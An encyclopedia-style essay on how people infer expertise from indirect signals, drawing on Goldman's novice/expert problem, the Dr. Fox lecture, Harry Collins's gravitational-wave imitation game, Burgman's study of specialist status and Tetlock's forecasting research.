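# Judging competence from indirect signals: how people and AI systems are taken for experts, and how the judgement is checked

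## How an evaluator infers competence without sharing it

Judging competence from indirect signals means estimating how good a person or AI system is at something from features that are easier to observe than the ability itself. A patient looks at a surgeon's diplomas. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule often has little to go on except how sure and orderly the reply sounds. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers now discuss this as the novice/expert problem, and it also arises in courtrooms, in hiring and in the testing of AI systems.

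Competence is the ability to get things right across the range of tasks in a field, including tasks not yet seen. Philosophical definitions of an expert are similar. Most later work on the problem starts from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which describes an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Range matters as much as accuracy. Grundmann, in *Experts*, notes that someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything will rarely be wrong, but nobody would call her an expert. He also imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can instantly get every answer from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always true, and an evaluator who sees only those answers will not notice that he can't do the mathematics himself as long as the friend keeps supplying them.

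A signal is an observable feature that an evaluator treats as evidence of competence, such as a degree, a confident tone or a test score. The evaluator is whoever makes the judgement, whether a layperson, a specialist, an employer or another AI model. An evaluator who lacks the relevant knowledge cannot check the answers directly. Checking an answer sometimes takes less knowledge than finding it, but often not much less, and an evaluator who could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones would have less need of the expert. Evaluators without that knowledge therefore rely on signals, and the accuracy of their judgement depends on how closely those signals correlate with competence.

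### What a signal is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are competent. Suppose also that 80% of the competent applicants show some signal, such as a fluent explanation of a technical problem, and that 20% of the others show it too. Then 160 competent applicants and 160 incompetent ones explain the problem fluently. An evaluator who hears such an explanation should raise her estimate of the chance that the applicant is competent from 20% to 50%.

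How much a signal changes the odds of competence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears among competent people than among incompetent people. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The applicant's odds of being competent were 1 to 4 before he spoke, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1 to 1. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so the signal would carry no information.

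If fluent explanations become easy to produce, so that 95% of competent applicants and 76% of the rest can give one, the ratio falls to 1.25. Among the 1,000 applicants, 190 competent and 608 incompetent people now show the signal, so the probability that any one of them is competent is 190 in 798, or about 24%. Listening has told the evaluator almost nothing, since 20% of all applicants are competent. She may not notice, because the signal has become more common among the people she would be glad to have hired, and nearly all her good hires will have explained things well. The signal is weak because so many of the 800 incompetent applicants also show it, and she never observes most of them at work.

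The evaluator can still learn from a missing signal. Of the 202 applicants who cannot give the fluent explanation, only 10, about 5%, are competent. A signal that is easy to produce can therefore still serve as a minimum requirement long after it has stopped identifying the competent applicants. To do more than that, a signal must remain harder for incompetent people to produce than for competent people. Economists call this a costly signal.

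Real evaluators rarely know these percentages. The arithmetic is useful mainly for drawing attention to the share of incompetent candidates who show the signal, which is easy to forget and hard to measure.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman studied a harder version of the evaluator's position, in which a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own in the field, or none that she trusts, so she cannot check the speakers against her own knowledge as a specialist could. She also has neither the time nor the means to become an expert before she must decide. Goldman asked whether she can still be justified in trusting one speaker more than the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought this too pessimistic. He observed that a juror who did not see the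 crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

Goldman's analysis depends on a distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot establish whether they are true, either because she does not understand the vocabulary or because she understands the statement but cannot test it. Exoteric statements are those she can assess. A statement can move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but on the day itself anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell whether it was right.

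He then lists five sources of evidence a novice can use. He does not claim the list is complete, and he rates some sources much higher than others.

A novice can learn something about two experts from how they argue, even though most of their premises are esoteric and she can seldom follow an argument to its conclusion and accept it on its merits. If one speaker answers every piece of evidence brought against him and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows the matter better. The novice can draw that conclusion by paying attention, without judging whether any single reply is sound. This method fails when the better debater is not the one who knows more, as Goldman concedes happens with coached witnesses.

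Grundmann describes a debate in which the more convincing speaker seems to have been the lesser expert. In January 2019, two professors disagreed on a German television talk show about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel traffic are harmful at levels near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick and trenchant. He had argued, with common sense on his side, that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and would be dead within months if the official view were correct. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited study after study. The audience was baffled, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Yet Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, while the epidemiologist was doing such research and the overwhelming majority of specialists agreed with him. Grundmann judges who was the better expert by research record and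 agreement among specialists, so the episode does not settle the toxicology, but it does show that performance in a debate can conflict with the other available signals of competence.

A novice can often find out what most experts believe. Their agreement is good evidence when many of them reached the same conclusion independently, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. It fails as evidence when their views are not independent. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word.

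He shows why with the same ratio as above. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The likelihood ratio of their joint belief is the product of two factors:

- the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false;
- the probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is true, divided by the probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is false.

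The first factor measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H. If Y agrees with X equally often whether X is right or wrong, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if he agrees only 40% of the time. If the odds of H again start at 1 to 4 and each expert has a ratio of 4, one expert's support raises the probability of H to 50%. A second, fully independent expert who agrees raises it to 80%, but one who only repeats the first expert's opinion leaves it at 50%. Y's agreement therefore adds evidence only if he had some chance of catching X's error, for example by running his own experiment or checking X's reasoning for faults.

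Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a record of agreement among established experts, who examined the candidate and found that he had mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The examiners could check what the novice cannot, but the novice must then judge whether the examiners are competent. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions were highly credentialed but had very doubtful expertise. Credentials also record past achievement, which may not reflect a person's present judgement. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. One has to measure whether people of high standing are generally more accurate than their colleagues.

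A novice who doesn't understand the science can usually still check an expert's interests and biases, starting with who is paying. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap alone does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund analyses of the drugs they expect to do well. Even so, if 95% of company-sponsored analyses avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little from one more that does. This check fails when a whole discipline shares a bias, such as an interest in making its evidence look strong to funders, because the novice then has no unbiased expert for comparison. Nor does a lack of bias show competence, since many honest, disinterested people are incompetent.

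Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is esoteric when she makes it, because a novice can't assess it then, but it becomes exoteric once the novice can see whether the eclipse happens. Similarly, someone with no idea how to fix an air conditioner can see that it runs again after a technician has treated it. Because the technician could have done countless other things, luck is a poor explanation, particularly if the repairs succeed repeatedly. Once a few people have proved themselves in this way, there is some reason to trust those they train and those they recommend. However, a juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right, and in many fields no such record exists. Grundmann names history and philosophy among the disciplines that make few predictions a layperson could test.

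### Does it take an expert to use the list?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, agrees that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them. But he objects that when a novice is truly at a loss, using them well requires the expertise she lacks.

His strongest example is agreement among experts. Goldman requires that the agreeing experts be at least partly independent, but scientists constantly and properly depend on one another. They share laboratories, accept results they could not reproduce, and ignore lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. How much of this is healthy differs by field, and only someone who knows the field can tell when it has gone too far. People who reject mainstream climate science usually concede that a consensus exists but call it groupthink, and a novice cannot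 test that charge.

Levy finds that other criteria on the list have the same problem. Frederick Seitz, who publicly supported industry-backed efforts to cast doubt on scientific findings, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, so people with strong credentials can be found on both sides of a lasting dispute. Both sides also face accusations of financial interest, since many scientists depend on grants for their salaries. Even a track record can be disputed. Studies of the 2008 recession estimate at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Researchers have not reconciled these findings, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

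Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field from their own reading of the evidence, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who applies Goldman's criteria to a live dispute is doing the same thing with less preparation. In practice, he thinks, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the established universities will trust the people those universities certify. The climate sceptic reasons the same way but starts from unreliable sources and institutions, and reminding him to check credentials will not help as long as he trusts those sources and institutions to tell him who is an expert.

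The best reply starts from cases where a layperson does not need to trust the expert beforehand. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, which predates Levy's paper, calls a field "obvious" if it produces some result whose success an ordinary adult can recognise. For example, a car that would not start this morning starts after the mechanic's visit, and aeroplanes rarely crash. A field without such results can gain support from one that has them. A layperson cannot judge a paper in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors run. It takes an expert to find an expert only in fields that have neither such results nor a link to a field that has them. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands, and suggests morality and the judgement of art as likely examples.

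Levy partly anticipates this. He grants that a record of repairs helps in choosing between two mechanics, but adds that where a track record is easy to read, people have already used it to settle the dispute. That seems correct, but it also means that the disputes that persist are the ones the criteria could not settle, and any method will look useless if it is judged only on those. Most evaluators are also in a better position than Levy's novice, who can only listen to two parties, one of which may be working hard to confuse her. An employer or an examiner can set a task with a clear outcome and repeat it with other candidates.

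The reply has limits. Planes that stay up are evidence that aeronautical engineering as a whole is competent, but to judge a particular engineer the layperson must trust a licensing body. Levy's description of trust extended from one thing to the next fits that step well enough. A result the layperson can judge may also reflect only part of the skill. If new brake pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

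Grundmann proposes instead that laypeople take membership of the scientific community as a sign of basic expertise and side with the majority of its members. This is sensible advice for most people most of the time. It is weaker as an answer to Levy, because it works only while science selects its members properly, and Grundmann expects laypeople to learn of any failure from others, such as journalists.

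Levy's objection therefore applies mainly where results are hidden or disputed. In *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between "show-it" and "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. They propose the distinction as a rough guide to when an evaluation of expertise needs more care.

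### Results, methods and what a test measures

An evaluator with access to a candidate still has to choose what to look at. *Evaluating expertise*, an October 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts a black-box model of an expert with a clear-box one. The black-box evaluator counts how often the expert has been right without asking how. This measures the accuracy she wants, provided there is a record to measure and she allows for chance. A commenter on the post gives the example of millions of people playing the stock market, of whom 29 get rich. An evaluator has to consider how many people played before crediting the 29 with skill.

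The clear-box evaluator looks at how the expert works. She asks how much relevant data the expert has seen, how quickly and accurately he learns of his mistakes, what reasons he has to be truthful, and how long he has thought about the question. She can do this even when the expert has no track record, and it gives her some idea of whether his skill will carry over to new cases and where it is likely to fail. She can also ask a third party, but then she needs one of these two models to judge the third party.

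Neither model is safe by itself. *Why and how to assess expertise*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had reviewed more than a thousand conference applications, invents two technology forecasters. Julie has 20 years of experience and a number of correct predictions, but says she mainly has a sense for these things. Kate explains which models she uses over which time spans, how she looks for ways a forecast could fail, and how she spends a week studying each miss. The post prefers Kate because technological forecasting gives little natural feedback and she has built some of her own. That is a fair point, but only Julie has a stated record, and Kate's account is only her own description of her methods. Anybody who has read the post could learn to give the same account. The post withholds a second set of questions because they are too easy to game. Publishing a good question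 raises the share of incompetent people who can answer it, which lowers the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation.

Results can also mislead when they measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. The same post gives the example of two piano teachers, Ned and Megan. Ned has won many awards and played at Carnegie Hall. Megan is the lesser pianist, but she times how fast a pupil recognises a chord, marks every error on the score and adjusts her lessons to what she finds. Awards are a good test of playing but have low construct validity as a test of teaching, so a parent who picks Ned because of his awards is choosing a teacher by how well he plays. Ned can point out that his pupils improve over the years, but he has never asked whether they would have improved without him.

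A test can give perfectly consistent results and still have this defect. The post describes a manager who tracks his team by counting the timed work sessions each member completes. The count is reliable, in that two people counting would agree, but it does not measure whether the team is reaching its goals. Once team members know the manager counts sessions, they also have a reason to complete more of them.

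*In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) reviews how judges and juries have handled forensic science, where the stakes are higher. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to consistently link a piece of evidence to a particular person or source. Courts nevertheless continued to admit bite-mark comparisons. A bite-mark examiner may have every qualification the discipline offers, and those qualifications may be valid evidence that he has learned its procedures, but they are not evidence that the procedures can identify a biter. According to the Innocence Project, a US organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has exposed.

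Martire contrasts this with a scene from the 1992 film *My Cousin Vinny*, which a US deputy attorney general recommended to forensic scientists in 2017 as a model of expert testimony. A prosecutor tests an out-of-work hairdresser, who grew up among mechanics, by asking for the ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a certain engine. She says it is a trick question because Chevrolet did not make that engine in 1955, then gives the timing for the 1964 model. The prosecutor accepts her expertise, and so does the audience. The question is a good test for someone who knows the answer, but few people in a cinema know when Chevrolet introduced an engine. They have to treat her reply as another indirect signal, judging it by its detail, her assurance and the prosecutor's reaction, all of which a scriptwriter can supply whether or not the date is right.

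An evaluator can get closer to measuring competence itself in four ways. She can ask questions with known answers and count the candidate's correct answers. She can set new tasks that require the same knowledge, to see whether the candidate can apply it where memory does not help. She can keep the content of an answer fixed and vary its presentation, so that any change in the verdict must come from the presentation. She can also observe what happens when people use the candidate's work in practice.

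## Passing as an expert: the Dr. Fox lecture and the sociologist who answered as a physicist

An evaluator who uses none of these methods has only the performance to go on. Psychiatrists and psychologists were in that position in 1970, when they heard Dr. Myron L. Fox speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" at a training conference in the University of Southern California School of Medicine. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. The speaker was Michael Fox, a Hollywood actor who knew nothing about the subject, but the audience believed that he came from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, had studied under the mathematician John von Neumann and was an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

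### The Dr. Fox lecture

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly arranged the lecture to find out what students' ratings of their teachers measure, and they published the result in 1973. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, the actor took phrases, but none of their meaning, from a *Scientific American* article on game theory. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) write that the actor was coached to use double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and to surround them with jokes and winning gestures. Armstrong (1980) puts the total audience at 55 people over three sessions, including social workers, educators and administrators. Each session set aside an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion.

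The listeners then answered eight yes-or-no questions. *Significance* reports, without separating the three audiences, that everyone said Fox had stimulated their thinking, 90% found his material well organised, and 90% found his presentation interesting. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, more cautiously reports that favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones in each audience and that nobody recognised the talk as nonsense.

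The original study had no second lecture by a real scientist and no examination afterwards, though some later summaries say it did. Education Week (2014) notes that the study lacked a control group, and Ware and Williams state that nobody tested the listeners or asked them how much they had learned. The 1973 paper claimed that the audience was under an "illusion" of having learned something, but Ware, who co-wrote it, later conceded that the study could not establish this.

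The missing comparison matters less for deciding how much evidence a good rating provides. If 90% of listeners call an impostor's lecture well organised, at most 100% can say the same of a real expert's. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100 divided by 90, or about 1.1, so a favourable answer hardly changes the odds that the speaker knows his subject. But this figure applies to one impostor, whom the researchers chose for his distinguished looks and authoritative voice and then coached. Most people who know nothing about game theory could not talk about it for an hour, so a fluent lecture from an uncoached speaker is still some evidence that he knows the subject.

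### Varying delivery and content separately

The Dr. Fox lecture combined invented credentials, a lively delivery and an unfamiliar subject, so the audiences' ratings could not separate the effects of the three. Ware and Williams hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He used three scripts, which covered 26, 14 and 4 teaching points, with short stories and circular discussion replacing the missing material. He delivered each script once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and once without.

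Ware and Williams divided 207 students at Southern Illinois University at random into six groups and showed each group one recording, with no introduction of the speaker. The students rated the lecture on 18 items and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The averages were:

| Delivery | Teaching points | Rating | Test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
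| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor spoke flatly, the students rated the lecture with the most content well above the other two. When he was lively, their ratings of the three lectures did not differ significantly, although the average test score fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as the content decreased. So a lively delivery hid a difference in content that students could otherwise detect.

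In the comparison that Ware and Williams call the most extreme, students rated the lively lecture with 4 points about the same as the flat one with 26. The two groups also had the same average test score, which makes the similar ratings less damning. Delivery affected the scores as well as the ratings, with students who saw the lively version scoring higher at each level of content. Ware and Williams could not say whether those students had learned more or had only tried harder. Some of the marks must also be luck, since a student who guessed every answer would average 6.5 if each question had four options.

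Neither the ratings nor the scores measured what the lecturer himself knew. The same actor gave all six lectures, and students had the highest average score after one that other people had scripted for him. Students' exam results are better evidence of good teaching than their ratings are. But they can mislead as evidence of the teacher's expertise, because the knowledge may come from someone else, as Max's answers came from his mathematician friend.

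When Williams and Ware repeated the experiment in 1976, they told some students about the test before the lecture and others only afterwards. Knight reports that ratings again did not reflect the content when the delivery was expressive.

Later experiments asked students how much they thought they had learned. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues compared a fluent instructor, who stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes, with a halting one, who slumped, looked away and read from notes. Students rated the fluent instructor higher and thought they had learned more from that lecture, but they had not. Ware and Williams, however, had found that lively delivery raised test scores. A possible explanation for the conflict is that a lively lecturer makes students try harder on the test, as Ware and Williams suspected.

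Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original recording to several samples of university students. They reversed the questionnaire for some students, in case people had agreed with whatever it asked, and gave others six-point scales. They also tried leaving out the introduction that presented Fox as an authority. The high ratings recurred in every sample, so the actor did not need his false credentials to get them. But when Peer and Babad asked directly about learning, the students did not believe they had learned from the lecture, although they had enjoyed it. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

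The two results on perceived learning are compatible. Carpenter's students heard a lecture with real content and overestimated how much they had learned. Fox's lecture had no content to learn, and students could notice this when asked. They may still have taken him for an expert, because they could blame the difficulty of the subject for learning nothing.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

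Fox's listeners could not check what he told them about game theory, but Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, submitted his answers to people who could. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all of their conferences. The magazine Physics World reports that he had studied no physics beyond A-level, the British school-leaving examination. Collins (2016) admits in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. But he could talk about the physics over lunch, and he thought he understood it well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

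*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO's detectors were to have arms 4 kilometres long, and its physicists had been working with a 40-metre prototype. Collins argued that they did not yet understand the noise in such instruments well enough to build the large ones. Barish answered that the prototype could already measure movements about as small as LIGO required, and that the large detectors only had to do the same over a longer distance. Collins saw the point and supplied the two lengths himself, 40 metres and 4,000. A gravitational wave stretches an arm by a certain fraction of its length, so a detector that registers the same movement in an arm 100 times as long can detect a wave 100 times weaker. Collins could follow this and argue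 back, but he had taken his own case from a disaffected LIGO scientist.

Collins then arranged a formal test, reported in 2006, that followed the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. Collins (2016) describes the procedure in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions; the rules excluded mathematical ones. A second gravitational-wave physicist and Collins answered them by email, through an intermediary who concealed their identities. One question, which Rivelles (2006) quotes in *Another hoax in physics?*, concerned an interferometer, a detector that uses laser light to measure changes in the distance between mirrors. The question was whether a radio wave could produce the same result as a gravitational wave if the end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges.

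Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two identified Collins as the physicist. United Press International's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gave the same figures. Rivelles, relying on a Brazilian newspaper, reports that seven judges chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one was undecided. Collins's own count is the better authority.

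The two judges' mistakes are weak evidence, since two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is that seven specialists could not decide. But the test compared Collins with only one physicist, who may have answered unusually badly.

Collins repeated the test in 2015, when he had largely lost touch with the field, and this time he included more people. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. Collins answered them, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers read the 72 answers in random order and gave each one from 1 to 4 points, so the highest possible total was 32. Collins reports these average totals:

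| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with such tests | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The specialists put Collins close to their colleagues and far above everyone else. With Collins as the only case and four markers, the two-point gap is too small to show whether he matched the physicists or fell short. In the bottom row, social scientists with no background in the matter gave every group nearly the same mark, because all the answers sounded about equally expert to them. Being a physicist was not enough to judge the answers either. One of the two physicists from other specialties gave the gravitational-wave physicists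 25 and Collins 19, and Collins suspects that this marker was responding to style, as people may also do when they vote on chatbot answers. The other's marks were close to random.

Being a physicist did not help much with the questions either. The specialists gave the astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked alongside gravitational-wave researchers, only two points more than they gave the social scientists. A physics doctorate would have been a weak sign of competence in this specialty.

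Collins also marked the papers himself, giving his own answers 28 and the physicists' 23. He had been sure that all the physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground. He had answered that wind changes the density of the air, which alters the gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground matter more, and Collins had missed the change. He discovered his mistake only after many inquiries. It had lost him few marks with the specialists, who still gave him 25.

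### Speaking a field's language and doing its work

Collins had acquired what he calls interactional expertise, which is mastery of a specialist group's language without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. He insists that his test was not a hoax and that he had understood the physics. In his view, managers of large scientific projects rely mainly on interactional expertise, and so do peer reviewers, who have seldom practised exactly what they are judging. He argues that even the physicists depend on it. Each of them masters one or two practical specialties, such as the design of mirror suspensions, and learns about the rest of the project as Collins did, by talking to colleagues.

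Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, that someone with enough immersion in a field's talk could match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Among their evidence is an experiment in which blind people tried to pass as sighted and sighted people tried to pass as blind. The blind participants succeeded 86% of the time and the sighted ones 13%, which fits the hypothesis because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. Collins and Evans admit that the hypothesis is hard to prove or refute, since a defender can blame any failure on too little exposure to the talk, and a critic can suspect that anyone who passes has picked up some of the practice.

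Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in which Collins and Evans set out the theory, objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists do not calculate in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many of them need no mathematics at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. The objection correctly identifies a limit of the test, which Collins passed after removing the part he would have failed. He had never hidden this, but it means that the nine judges' verdicts are evidence about his understanding and not about his ability to do physics.

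The reviewer also thinks that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who can pass the test. The 2015 marks count somewhat against this, since specialists rated Collins's answers much higher than the astronomers' and astrophysicists'. But a referee may have to find a mistake in a calculation, and neither test required that. The review in American Scientist makes a different objection, that the theory suits problems that plainly belong to one specialty better than those over which several specialties compete. Gravitational-wave detection in 2006 was about as clear a case of a single specialty as Collins could have found.

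The theory grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Collins replied that an individual can learn a way of life from conversation alone, but that computers could not learn this way because they could not take part in social life. In 2016 he still called fluent speech in computers a distant dream. Language models have since become fluent, mainly by training on text. Collins's fluency was informative because he needed decades among physicists to answer their questions convincingly. An evaluator can no longer assume that a fluent answer about a specialty took similar effort.

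Collins also doubted that text was enough, and gave a case from his own fieldwork. Joseph Weber was a pioneer of gravitational wave research, but his colleagues had come to reject his claims to have detected the waves. In 1996 he published a paper reporting a new correlation in his old data. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. Physicists had stopped taking Weber seriously, but an outsider could not have learned this from the paper. Nearly twenty years later, it passed the automatic screening of a large physics preprint server.

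### Questions that would have exposed them

Fox took questions for half an hour, and his replies satisfied his listeners. Knight writes that the researchers had contrived this part too. A single game theorist in the room could have asked Fox to define a basic term and judged the reply.

A psychiatrist could have tested the actor with a question whose answer she could check herself. Suppose two clinics must each decide whether to share their night staff. If both share, each gains 3. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. If neither shares, each gains 1. Which choice is better for a clinic, whatever the other one does? Anyone who has taken an introductory game theory course will answer at once that it should not share, and the psychiatrist can confirm this by comparing 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. The actor could not have avoided the question with jokes and jargon, but it is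 easy enough that he might have worked out the answer. To learn how much he knew, she would have needed several such problems, some of them harder.

Conceptual questions like these would not have exposed Collins, because he understood the concepts. He had fluently answered questions from people who knew the answers, which was good evidence of understanding, whereas Fox's fluency was evidence of little beyond his acting. To find the limit of Collins's competence, the physicists would have had to ask him to do something other than explain, such as calculate the weakest wave a detector could register from its noise measurements. By his own account, he could not have begun.

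## Specialists ranked by status and by accuracy

The physicists who marked Collins's answers could read what he had written. More often, specialists have to judge which of their colleagues are likely to be right before seeing any answers, for example when a government agency wants a panel on a new plant disease. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well they do this.

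In 2010, 123 people from medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation took part in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Some were near-novices, while others had decades of experience and more than 200 publications. The participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for only about a minute. Each then privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the meeting's topic. A person's average rating from the others was the measure of their status.

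The researchers then asked five to ten questions with numerical answers taken from unpublished experiments, regulatory databases and similar sources. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw one another's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again in private. The accuracy score measured how far the best guesses were from the true values.

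People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them. The correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly, ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. The table gives the correlation of colleagues' ratings with four other measures. It reverses the paper's signs for accuracy, so a positive number means better-regarded people were more accurate.

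| Workshop | People tested | Years of experience | Publications | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
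| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations with accuracy is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the accurate people and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

The results support a slightly milder conclusion. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the workshops were too small to detect a modest relationship. Nine of the twelve correlations are positive, and their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. With a correlation of that size, the better-regarded of two participants would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, which is little better than chance. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because a test of five to ten questions measures accuracy imprecisely.

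The paper draws the same conclusion about experience and publications, but less directly, because it reports how they relate to a person's status rather than to accuracy. It also compares specialists only with one another. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts estimated facts in their own area better than laypeople did, so status may still distinguish specialists from outsiders even if it ranks the specialists poorly.

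An organiser who can't test anyone can instead average the answers people give after a group discussion. Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, and the average of a group's second answers was generally at least as good as the answers of its best-regarded member, except in the risk analysis workshop, where the best-regarded person slightly beat the average.

### Fame and forecasts

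The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a much larger group for about 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that 284 experts made 28,000 forecasts. According to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with Tetlock, the experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and made predictions inside and outside their own areas.

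A typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. Jason Collins's summary *Expert Political judgment* reports that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which accounts of the book often omit. But neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made a forecaster more accurate.

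Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on Tetlock's results, reports that fame was mildly correlated with lower accuracy among experts. Accuracy correlated most strongly with style of thinking. Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas, forecast better than his "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything and scored slightly below random guessing.

The specialists in Burgman's study rated other specialists, and their ratings were probably a little better than chance. A pundit's fame comes from editors and audiences, who seldom count the pundit's correct predictions. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his major finding was how overconfident political experts are. Broadcasters may prefer people who sound certain, which would explain the negative correlation between fame and accuracy,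 although a mild correlation cannot establish that. Style of thinking is a better signal of accuracy than fame, but a pundit who has read the book can learn to sound like one of Tetlock's "foxes".

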